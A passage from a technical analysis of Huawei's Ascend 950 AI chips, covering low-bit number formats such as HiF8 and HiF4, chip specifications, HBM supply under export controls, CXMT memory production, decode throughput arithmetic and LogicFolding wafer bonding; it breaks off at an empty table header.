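Huawei also reduced the chip's minimum memory read from 512 bytes to 128. This helps with scattered data, such as the short rows that a recommendation model looks up all over a very large table. A row of 64 16-bit numbers takes 128 bytes, so a chip that reads 512 bytes to get it wastes three quarters of its bandwidth. The 910C's 3.2 TB/s would then deliver only 0.8 TB/s of useful data. The 950PR has half the 910C's bandwidth but would deliver twice as much useful data in this case. The smaller reads make no difference for long, continuous stretches of weights.

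The two compute dies of the 950 share 128 MB of L2 cache, which the hardware keeps coherent between them. Each die in the 910C has its own 192 MB, so the 950 has a third as much L2 cache in total. Cache takes up a lot of area, so reducing it may be one way Huawei made room for cores on the smaller dies.

### Why shorter numbers need less silicon

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 8 × 8 = 64 of these one-bit products, while two 4-bit numbers need 16. Halving the length of the numbers therefore cuts the circuitry for these products to a quarter.

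Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the size and a mantissa that holds the digits. To multiply two numbers, the circuit multiplies their mantissas and adds their exponents. A name such as E4M3 means 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. The mantissa also has a leading 1 that the chip does not store but must include in the multiplication.

| Format | Mantissa bits to multiply | One-bit products |
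|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 |

The rest of the matrix unit shrinks much less than the multipliers, because the adders still have to keep many more bits than the inputs have and the wires still have to deliver the data. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng et al., 2026) describes the Cube as an array of elements that each take in 256 bits at a time, enough for 16 numbers of 16 bits, 32 of 8 bits or 64 of 4 bits. Halving the number of bits per input therefore doubles the Cube's throughput, even though the multipliers shrink by more than half.

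Shorter numbers also take less memory and bandwidth. During decode, when the chip spends most of its time reading weights, these savings can matter more than the faster arithmetic.

### HiF8 and the other 8-bit formats

An 8-bit format can gain range only by losing precision, so FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3, which has finer steps, and E5M2, which covers a wider range. Training often uses both because gradients, the corrections a model learns from, vary in size much more than weights do. MXFP8 keeps the fine steps of E4M3 and extends the range by storing one shared scale factor for every 32 numbers.

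Huawei's own format, HiF8, changes the split between exponent and mantissa according to the size of the number. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*, define it with a short code after the sign that gives the length of the exponent. The remaining bits go to the mantissa:

| Size of the number | Mantissa bits |
|---|---|
| 1/8 to 16 | 3 |
| 1/128 to 1/8, and 16 to 256 | 2 |
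| 1/32,768 to 1/128, and 256 to 32,768 | 1 |

Including its smallest values, HiF8 covers 38 powers of two, almost as many as FP16's 40 and far more than E4M3's 18. HiF8 alone can therefore replace both versions of FP8.

No chip supported HiF8 in 2024, so the researchers simulated it by rounding numbers to values that HiF8 can represent and calculating in a longer format. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way on 8.85 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 8.74, compared with 8.71 with FP16. Converting already trained models to HiF8 was riskier. LLaMA-65B's perplexity rose only from 3.13 to 3.16, but OPT-66B's rose from 7.74 to 106.9, which makes the model useless. SmoothQuant, a method that evens out extreme values before rounding, reduced OPT-66B's perplexity to 7.92.

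Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, found a possible reason why HiF8 is better suited to training than to converting finished models. Most weights in the language model Qwen3-8B lie between 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁵, where HiF8 has only one or two mantissa bits. Multiplying the weights by 128 before rounding would move them into the range where HiF8 has three. The researchers found that this kind of scaling brought HiF8's rounding error close to that of MXFP8.

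Rounding both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results) to HiF8 lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks by only 0.3%, even without scaling. Huawei's openPangu-7B lost 2.2%, and SmoothQuant removed the loss. Huawei advertises HiF8 as nearly as precise as FP16, and these results mostly support that claim if developers calibrate the more sensitive models.

### Four-bit formats and their accuracy

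A 4-bit number has 16 codes. In the E2M1 format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. These values are too few to cover a whole weight matrix, so 4-bit formats divide the matrix into blocks and store a scale factor with each block. The chip multiplies each 4-bit value by its block's scale factor to approximate the original weight.

A single large number can reduce the accuracy of the other numbers in its block, because they all share a scale. Suppose that the largest number in a block is 6 and the scale is 1. A weight of 0.2 in the same block rounds to 0, because it is closer to 0 than to 0.5, the next value the format can represent. Nvidia's NVFP4 reduces this error by using smaller blocks and more precise scales than MXFP4, an industry standard that allows only powers of two as scales.

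Huawei's HiF4 uses even larger blocks but adds finer scales inside them. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives every group of eight numbers an extra bit that can double its scale, and does the same for every group of four. In the example, the group containing the 6 would use steps of 1, while a group of small numbers could use steps of 0.25. The weight of 0.2 would become 0.25 instead of 0.

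| Format | Numbers per block | Bits per number, with scales | Squared rounding error (HiF4 = 1) | Ascend support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 1.89 | 950 onwards |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 1.32 | None |
| HiF4 | 64 | 4.5 | 1 | 960 onwards (planned) |

The error figures come from matrices of random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, and errors in real models may differ. HiF4 also needs simpler hardware than NVFP4, because its one-bit scales require only a shift, not a multiplication. Luo and colleagues estimate that HiF4 adds about a third as much area to an existing matrix unit as NVFP4 does and uses about 10% less power.

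Researchers tested fully trained language models by rounding both weights and activations to four bits. The only correction was the extra scale factor that NVFP4 normally uses for each whole matrix. The scores are percentages.

| Model and test | BF16 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiF4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
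| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 78.4 | 72.0 | 78.6 | 76.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| openPangu-7B, MATH-500 | 89.8 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B, mean of 8 tests | 73.4 | – | 71.0 | 71.7 | Luo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, mean of 10 tests | 85.4 | – | 85.2 | 86.4 | Luo and colleagues |

HiF4 and NVFP4 perform similarly, and MXFP4 is clearly worse. Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B lost 10.2% of its average score with MXFP4 and 3.5% with HiF4. The best correction method that Zhao and colleagues tried still left MXFP4 with a loss of 6.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher with HiF4 than with BF16, but this is probably noise, since rounding should not improve a model.

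Training in four bits is harder, because rounding can wipe out small gradients. Taghian and colleagues trained Llama3-8B from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Compared with BF16, the final loss (prediction error) was 0.85% higher with HiF4, 0.99% higher with NVFP4 and 1.44% higher with MXFP4. The difference between HiF4 and NVFP4 is too small to mean much. It is more useful to Huawei that HiF4 needed only one additional technique, while the other formats needed three, because these techniques run in longer formats and use up some of the time that 4-bit arithmetic saves. Frontier models train on far more tokens, and problems may appear only later in such runs.

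Huawei researchers wrote all of these papers and simulated the formats throughout, so the results are evidence about accuracy but not about speed.

The 950 most likely supports MXFP4, but how well is slightly unclear. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list MXFP4 support for the 950PR, and Huawei gives an MXFP4 speed for a card already on sale. But Huawei's guide to the newer core leaves MXFP4 out of the Cube's list of formats, and Taghian and colleagues wrote that no Ascend chip could yet run it natively. They may have had only the older chips in mind.

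The low accuracy of MXFP4 is a bigger problem for the 950. According to Luo and colleagues, developers currently use the format only for weights, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss models, and keep activations in a longer format. Storing the weights in MXFP4 saves memory, but the chip has to multiply in the longer format, so its 4-bit arithmetic goes unused. For most work on the 950, the FP8 figure is therefore a better guide to its speed than the FP4 figure.

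### Specifications, advertised and on sale

The table's figures for the 950 come mainly from Huawei's architecture white paper, as copied by Lockwood. Those for the 960 and 970 are targets from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, which Tom's Hardware also tabulated. Throughput is in TFLOPS.

| Chip | Basis of the figures | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | Shipped, best version | 400 | None | None | 64 GB | – |
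| 910C | Shipped | about 780 | None | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Announced in 2025 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR, 32 cores | White paper | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR, 28 cores | On sale as the Atlas 350 card | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| 950DT, 36 cores | White paper | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT, apparently 28 cores | Listed in the Atlas 650E server | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
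| 960 | Target for 2027 | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | Target for 2028 | – | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The Atlas 350 went on sale on 20 March 2026. It is about 20% slower than the chip Huawei announced in 2025, and in BF16 it reaches 54% of the 910C's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) cites a price of 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000. Huawei advertised the card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but it based that claim on the card's FP4 speed, and the H20 does not support FP4 natively.

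The 950DT may show a similar gap between the best version and the one customers get. Huawei lists a server with eight 950DTs at 3.40 PFLOPS in BF16, or 425 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 28-core version rather than the 36-core one.

### The 910C and the 950 at equal precision

The 780 TFLOPS figure for the 910C is the 300 PFLOPS of Huawei's 384-chip system divided by the number of chips. In slides from April, Huawei (2026) gives 800 TFLOPS for its 2024 chip, presumably the 910C. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the 910C has 48 cores, 24 on each die. If they ran at 1.8 GHz, like those of the 910B3, the total would be 752 TFLOPS. Excluding the vector units would reduce the 780 figure to about 734 TFLOPS.

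| | 910C | 950DT, 36 cores | 950DT ÷ 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 throughput | 780 TFLOPS | 547 TFLOPS | 0.70 |
| Area of compute dies | about 1,330 mm² | about 800 mm² | 0.60 |
| BF16 throughput per mm² | 0.59 TFLOPS | 0.68 TFLOPS | 1.17 |
| Throughput in the shortest floating-point format | 780 TFLOPS (BF16) | 2,007 TFLOPS (FP4) | 2.57 |

The last row is the headline gain, and it is the product of two changes:

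> 2.57 = 0.70 (same format, new chip) × 3.67 (FP4 instead of BF16)

The entire gain comes from the shorter number format, which also offsets a 30% loss in speed at equal precision. With FP8 instead of FP4, the speed is only 1.33 times the 910C's BF16 speed.

Even that comparison overstates the 950's advantage, because the 910C also supports the 8-bit integer format INT8. If INT8 runs at twice the FP16 rate, as it does on the newer core, the 910C reaches about 1,500 trillion operations per second, compared with the 950's 1,034 trillion in FP8. A model that works well in INT8 would then gain no arithmetic speed from the new chip. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, both Qwen3-8B and openPangu-7B lost at most 0.5% in INT8.

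Huawei's ratings also indicate where the 17% gain per mm² comes from. The Cube runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while the vector units contribute the same amount to both totals. The difference between the FP8 total of 1,034 TFLOPS and the BF16 total of 547 is therefore the Cube's BF16 speed, 487 TFLOPS, and the vector units supply the other 60. With 36 cores and 8,192 Cube operations per core per cycle, this implies a clock of 1.65 GHz. The vector units must then perform 1,024 operations per core per cycle, twice as many as in the 910B.

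By the same method, the 910C's clock is about 1.87 GHz. Compared with the 910C, the 950 has 25% more cores per mm² and 6% more operations per core, but a 12% slower clock:

> 1.25 × 1.06 × 0.88 ≈ 1.17

SMIC's N+3 process, which Epoch AI expects the 950 to use, is about 22% denser than N+2. The higher density alone could account for most of the extra cores. Moving I/O to separate dies and shrinking the cache should have made room for even more cores, so Huawei probably used some of the area for SIMT, the larger vector units and the new formats. The slower clock may result from a power limit or from SMIC's transistors, but Huawei has not explained it.

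Huawei's next two generations, the 960 and 970, cannot repeat the speed gain from shorter formats, because their planned FP4 throughput is still twice their FP8 throughput, as on the 950. HiF4 should make the 960's 4-bit arithmetic accurate enough for more models, but it does not raise peak speed.

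## Memory: stockpiled, domestic and lower-bandwidth substitutes

The Ascend 950's faster arithmetic is only useful if its memory can keep up, and memory is the component Huawei finds hardest to replace. Three foreign companies make almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they can no longer legally sell their latest AI memory to Chinese chipmakers. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of global HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

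### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as ordinary computer memory (DRAM). It is faster because each stack has far more data lines:

> bandwidth per stack = data lines × bits per second per line ÷ 8

HBM3E is the memory generation in most of today's AI chips. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, and each line runs at up to 9.6 billion bits per second (Gb/s), according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The stack's total bandwidth is therefore up to about 1.2 TB/s. A stack holds 24 GB with eight memory dies or 36 GB with twelve.

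To connect the dies vertically, the manufacturer has to run wires through the silicon itself:

1. It makes a wafer of DRAM dies, etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias (TSVs).
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds away the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick and the copper is exposed.
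3. It adds tiny solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies and discards the bad ones.
4. It stacks the good dies on a base die, which handles communication with the processor, and joins them through the bumps.
5. It tests the finished stack and sends it to a packaging firm, which mounts it beside the logic die.

Thin dies warp and crack easily, and each has thousands of connections that must line up with those of the next die. Heat from the lower dies also has to escape through the ones above. As with chip packages, one bad joint can ruin the whole stack, so taller stacks are harder to make. If 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly, each die bonds successfully about 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive.

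Export controls affect these steps unevenly. Epoch AI lists the main foreign toolmakers for each:

| Step | Main foreign toolmakers | Under US export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting it into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
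| Gluing wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Inspecting the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Chinese manufacturers can therefore buy most of the equipment for thinning and stacking. They have more trouble with the TSVs and the DRAM itself, because the controls also limit access to some of the most advanced tools for making memory dies.

### Where Huawei gets its memory

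Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend chips each source of memory could supply in 2026:

| Source | Type of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile from 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Mostly HBM2E | 910C | 430,000 |
| CXMT and XMC | Domestic HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | HBM3 or HBM3E | 950DT | 80,000 |
| Probably CXMT | Not standard HBM | 950PR | 750,000 |

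The stockpile dates mainly from the last months of 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16 GB HBM stacks before the export rule took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of these stacks in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Allowing for packages that failed, this took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips and saved part of the stockpile.

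Huawei can't simply reuse the old memory stacks in its newest chip, the 950DT. Most are HBM2E, two generations behind HBM3E, and each supplies 0.4 TB/s in the 910C. The 950DT has room for four stacks and needs 1 TB/s from each. Four of the old stacks would give it only 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s in total.

The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI attributed unusual increases in two distributors' revenue to smuggled HBM and converted the money into memory at $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' sources. If the distributors charged more than $15 per GB, the same revenue would correspond to less memory.

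Other reports also suggest that Huawei still depends on foreign HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), Huawei reportedly told some clients that its next Ascend chip would still rely mostly on Korean HBM from unofficial channels. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with a September Reuters report that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

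### CXMT's and XMC's HBM in late 2026

CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. By August 2026 it was making small quantities, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. This was risk production, meaning CXMT made the memory before it had finished qualifying the process. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

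Only about 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and another with changes meant to improve the yield. One source expected the memory to cost more than foreign equivalents.

HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) appears to give separate yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them. Their product, 21%, matches the lower end of Reuters' range. The separate figures are not in Reuters' own story, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, CXMT loses far more memory in making the dies, where export controls are also tighter, than in stacking them. The same article says that CXMT stacks eight dies, each with about 3,000 TSVs.

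CXMT is setting aside much more of its capacity for HBM. Epoch AI cites these estimates from SemiAnalysis and treats them as rates for the end of each year:

| Year | Wafers per month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

At a 25% yield, 30,000 wafers produce only as much usable HBM as about 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix's 70% yield, assuming the same number of dies per wafer.

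Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory manufacturer based in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028. Those shares may be too high, since the two companies that Tom's Hardware names as testing CXMT's HBM3E, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, both compete with Huawei.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM in 2026 also looks optimistic. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so a wafer that CXMT started in August would end up in a finished chip in January 2027. CXMT could have supplied Huawei with an older generation of HBM sooner, but Epoch AI describes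 CXMT's output at the start of 2026 as extremely limited.

### HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0, and describes both as HBM of its own design. When it announced them in 2025, it did not disclose how it would manufacture or package them, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Downing's November 2026 article still described Huawei as shipping HBM "without a named source".

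HiZQ performs like recent HBM. The full version holds 144 GB and supplies 4 TB/s. According to Huawei's documentation, it has four stacks, so each must hold 36 GB and supply 1 TB/s. A twelve-die HBM3E stack has the same capacity, and 1 TB/s is a little over 80% of its maximum speed. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth. This version likely has four eight-die stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make than twelve-die ones. Epoch AI points out that it can't be a full version with one broken stack, because that would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s.

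CXMT's memory may still be too slow. Standard HBM3 runs at 6.4 Gb/s per line, so four stacks would supply 3.3 TB/s. To reach 4 TB/s, CXMT's stacks would have to run about 22% faster.

HiBL is harder to identify. It supplies 1.6 TB/s, half as much as the 910C's memory, with the same capacity of 128 GB. Epoch AI thinks that it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, for three reasons:

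- In a purported image of the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which needs very short wires.
- The bandwidth is low for HBM but plausible for a large number of LPDDR modules.
- Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

The specifications of the cheaper version of the 950PR give some further support. It has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, both exactly seven eighths of the full version's. This suggests eight modules of 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s each, with one missing or switched off. An LPDDR5 module with 256 data lines, each running at the standard 6.4 Gb/s, would supply almost exactly 0.2 TB/s. To supply the same bandwidth, a normal HBM stack would have to run at half the speed of the old HBM2E in the 910C. But Huawei could also have used four HBM stacks at HBM2E speed and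 switched off half of one.

The main evidence that HiBL is true HBM is Huawei's own description, which the trade press has largely repeated. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*, for example, presents HiBL as a major step towards independence from foreign HBM. Huawei may be using "HBM" loosely for any memory with high bandwidth. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have made a custom design somewhere between LPDDR and HBM, since Huawei has little reason to follow an industry standard if it buys from only one supplier.

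LPDDR or something similar is the most likely explanation, but this is based on an unconfirmed photograph and indirect evidence. Identifying the memory dies and measuring their connections in a teardown could confirm or rule this out.

### One compute die for prefill and decode

Both versions of the 950 use the same compute die. Huawei can make these dies before it knows how much HBM will be available, then package some with HiBL and others with HiZQ. This saves its scarce HBM for work that needs it. Nvidia sells a chip with a similar balance of compute and memory bandwidth, the RTX Pro 6000, which has 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

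An operator can process a prompt on a 950PR and then send the resulting KV cache to a 950DT, which writes the answer. This division makes sense because the two chips differ widely in how many operations per byte they need to stay busy. The calculation uses FP8 and the fastest version of each chip in Huawei's white paper:

> 950PR: 919 TFLOPS ÷ 1.6 TB/s ≈ 570 operations per byte
>
> 950DT: 1,034 TFLOPS ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 260 operations per byte

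In FP8, each weight takes one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the 950PR must therefore process about 290 tokens each time it reads the weights, while the 950DT must process about 130. A prompt of a few thousand tokens exceeds both thresholds, but during decode each user contributes only one token at a time.

Take a model with 70 billion weights that uses all of them for every token. In FP8 the weights take 70 GB, and each token requires about 140 billion operations. Suppose that every user has 4,000 tokens of text and that the model has the same attention layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each user's KV cache then takes about 0.66 GB in FP8. The table gives the minimum time for one pass through the model, at full bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed:

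| Work | Chip | Reading memory | Arithmetic | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, one prompt of 4,000 tokens | 950PR | 44 ms | 609 ms | 0.61 seconds |
| | 950DT | 18 ms | 542 ms | 0.54 seconds |
| Decode, one user | 950PR | 44 ms | 0.2 ms | 23 tokens/s |
| | 950DT | 18 ms | 0.1 ms | 57 tokens/s |
| Decode, 32 users | 950PR | 57 ms | 5 ms | 18 tokens/s per user, 560 in total |
| | 950DT | 23 ms | 4 ms | 44 tokens/s per user, 1,410 in total |

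The slower memory makes no difference to prefill. The 950DT is 12% faster there only because it has more active cores. For decode, the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast, which matches the ratio of the two memory bandwidths.

Serving more users doesn't solve the problem in this example. Each additional user adds 0.66 GB of data to every pass. The 950PR takes 0.41 ms to read that data but only 0.15 ms to do the added arithmetic. Reading also takes slightly longer than the arithmetic on the 950DT, so neither chip would reach its peak arithmetic speed in decode, however many users it served. The full 950PR would also run out of memory at about 88 users.

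Using fewer bits per weight helps more. TrendForce notes that the same model takes 35 GB in FP4. At that size, a 950PR could produce about 45 tokens a second for a single user.

The example also suggests a use for partly defective dies. A 28-core 950DT has only 804 TFLOPS in FP8, but with the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth it would be just as fast in decode. Even the 96 GB version can hold the 91 GB needed for the model and 32 users. The 28-core chip would be slower in training, which needs more arithmetic.

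Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. When the chip reads an expert's weights, it can use them only for the tokens assigned to that expert. The chip therefore needs even more users to keep its arithmetic units busy, so slow memory can hurt decode even more than it does here.

### Whether the 950DT arrived on time

In June, a Huawei Cloud executive said the company would deploy the 950DT on its own cloud in August, ahead of the planned fourth-quarter launch, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). A small number of chips would be enough for a first deployment in Huawei's own data centres.

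Large deliveries may not come until the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to brokerage research cited in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), published on 30 November. The research described production capacity as the main constraint, while the 950PR was already in mass production. Neither report confirms that Huawei carried out the August plan, so it is unclear whether the chip met its original date.

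Huawei has not named the supplier of the 950DT's memory. The 96 GB version better suits CXMT's eight-die stacks, and Huawei already lists a server that uses that version. But given the timing of its HBM3E production, CXMT probably did not supply memory for large numbers of 950DTs in 2026. Early chips could plausibly use foreign HBM, particularly the 144 GB version if it needs twelve-die stacks.

### What the 960 and 970 need

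The next generation, due in early 2027, will need even better memory. The 960DT's planned 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s are respectively 2 and 2.4 times the figures for the full 950DT. Huawei has not published the number of stacks, but eight would be a natural choice:

| Chip | Bandwidth | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, four stacks | 4 TB/s | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s |
| 960DT, if it has eight | 9.6 TB/s | 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
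| 970, if it has eight | 14.4 TB/s | 36 GB | 1.8 TB/s |

On this assumption, the 960DT needs twelve-die HBM3E running at almost its maximum speed. CXMT's current stacks have eight dies and perform more like HBM3. Eight of these stacks at standard HBM3 speed would give the 960DT only 192 GB of memory and 6.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Unless CXMT improves very quickly, Huawei will have to use foreign memory for the first 960DTs or sell a slower version.

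The 970 would need memory stacks that no Chinese manufacturer has yet announced. Epoch AI estimates that these stacks would probably perform between HBM3E and HBM4, and takes Huawei's target as a sign that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach that level by the end of 2028. Foreign manufacturers are already well beyond it. At the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in February 2027, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack with 4.35 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the entire 950DT has.

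Huawei will present a custom HBM at the same conference. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that it has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4, and five layers joined by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads directly instead of using solder bumps. Having more lines lets each one run more slowly. To supply 1.2 TB/s, a stack with 4,096 lines needs only 2.3 Gb/s per line, compared with 9.4 Gb/s for one with 1,024. Huawei could therefore get high bandwidth from slower memory dies. Epoch AI reports that export controls do not cover the machines for bonding whole wafers.

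The difficulty is yield, because Huawei's method bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, so the good dies can't be picked out first. If 80% of the dies in each layer worked, only 33% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die, although spare circuits could make some of the others usable. At the 30% die yield reported for CXMT's HBM3E, almost no stacks would work. Five layers also hold less data than eight or twelve unless each layer has a higher capacity.

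ISSCC accepts only designs with measurements from real silicon, according to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). Huawei therefore presumably has a working sample, but that is little evidence that it can make the memory in volume. Huawei has not said whether any Ascend chip will use the memory.

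## LogicFolding: stacking logic on logic

Huawei already uses hybrid bonding in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which reached customers in September 2026. The chip consists of two dies fused face to face. Huawei calls the design method LogicFolding and plans to bring it to its Ascend AI chips around 2030. Folding could give an accelerator far more transistors per mm² than SMIC can print in one layer, so much of Huawei's hope of catching up after 2030 depends on it.

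### Delay as the target

The reasoning comes from He Tingbo (2026), the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*. She argues that chipmakers wanted small transistors because they switch faster and sit closer together, so signals arrive sooner. She concludes that a company that can no longer shrink its transistors should measure progress by delay, which she writes as τ (tau), and look for other ways to reduce it.

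The symbol comes from circuit theory, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* notes in its report on her keynote speech. To send a bit, a transistor has to charge or discharge a wire, and the time this takes is proportional to

> τ = R × C

where R is the wire's resistance and C is its capacitance, the amount of charge it takes up per volt. Both grow with length, so a signal needs about four times as long to cross a plain wire that is twice as long. Designers break up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that refresh the signal. The delay then grows only in proportion to the length, but the buffers take up area and power.

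Huawei (2026) applies the idea at four levels:

| Level | Source of the delay | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Transistors and the wires next to them | Lower resistance and stray capacitance |
| Circuit | Wires between logic gates | LogicFolding |
| Chip | Computing and fetching data | Joint design of software, architecture and silicon |
| System | Messages between chips | UnifiedBus, Huawei's network for its AI clusters |

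The physical claim applies to the first two levels. Shorter wires have less resistance and capacitance, which saves time and energy. At the other two levels, τ stands for something else, such as the time a message takes to pass through several communication protocols. He Tingbo combines the four delays in a single function but does not define it.

She also proposes that τ should fall by a fixed factor every year: about 1.3 for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. These factors come from Huawei's production experience, not a derivation. Her schedule raises the clock speed of the Kirin's fastest CPU core from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, or about 9% a year, so most of the factor of 1.3 would have to come from something else.

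The τ scaling "law" is therefore best understood as a Huawei development programme. Huawei says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chips under it since 2020, but the first one with LogicFolding came out only this year. Whether LogicFolding works is a separate question that can be settled by measurement.

### Bonding two wafers face to face

LogicFolding starts with two finished wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring:

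1. The factory covers the top of each wafer with oxide and a dense grid of copper pads, then polishes the surface until it is almost perfectly flat.
2. It turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other to within 0.5 µm and presses them together.
3. It heats the pair slowly. The two oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads expand towards each other and fuse.
4. It thins one wafer to expose the TSVs, which carry power and outside signals into the stack, and cuts the pair into chips.

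The bonding pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring copper pads, determines what a designer can do with the stack. Wires in the top metal layer of each Kirin die have a pitch of 720 nm. If the pads had the same pitch, every wire in that layer could go straight up into the other die. If the pads are much further apart, a signal has to travel sideways to reach one, which adds back the resistance and capacitance that folding is meant to remove. He Tingbo says the bonding pitch should be less than about three times the pitch of the top metal.

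In September, He Tingbo (2026) gave the pitch for each generation in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. The pitch determines the number of links per mm², because halving it makes room for four times as many pads in the same area.

| Generation | Bonding pitch | Multiple of top-metal pitch | Links per mm² | Links per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
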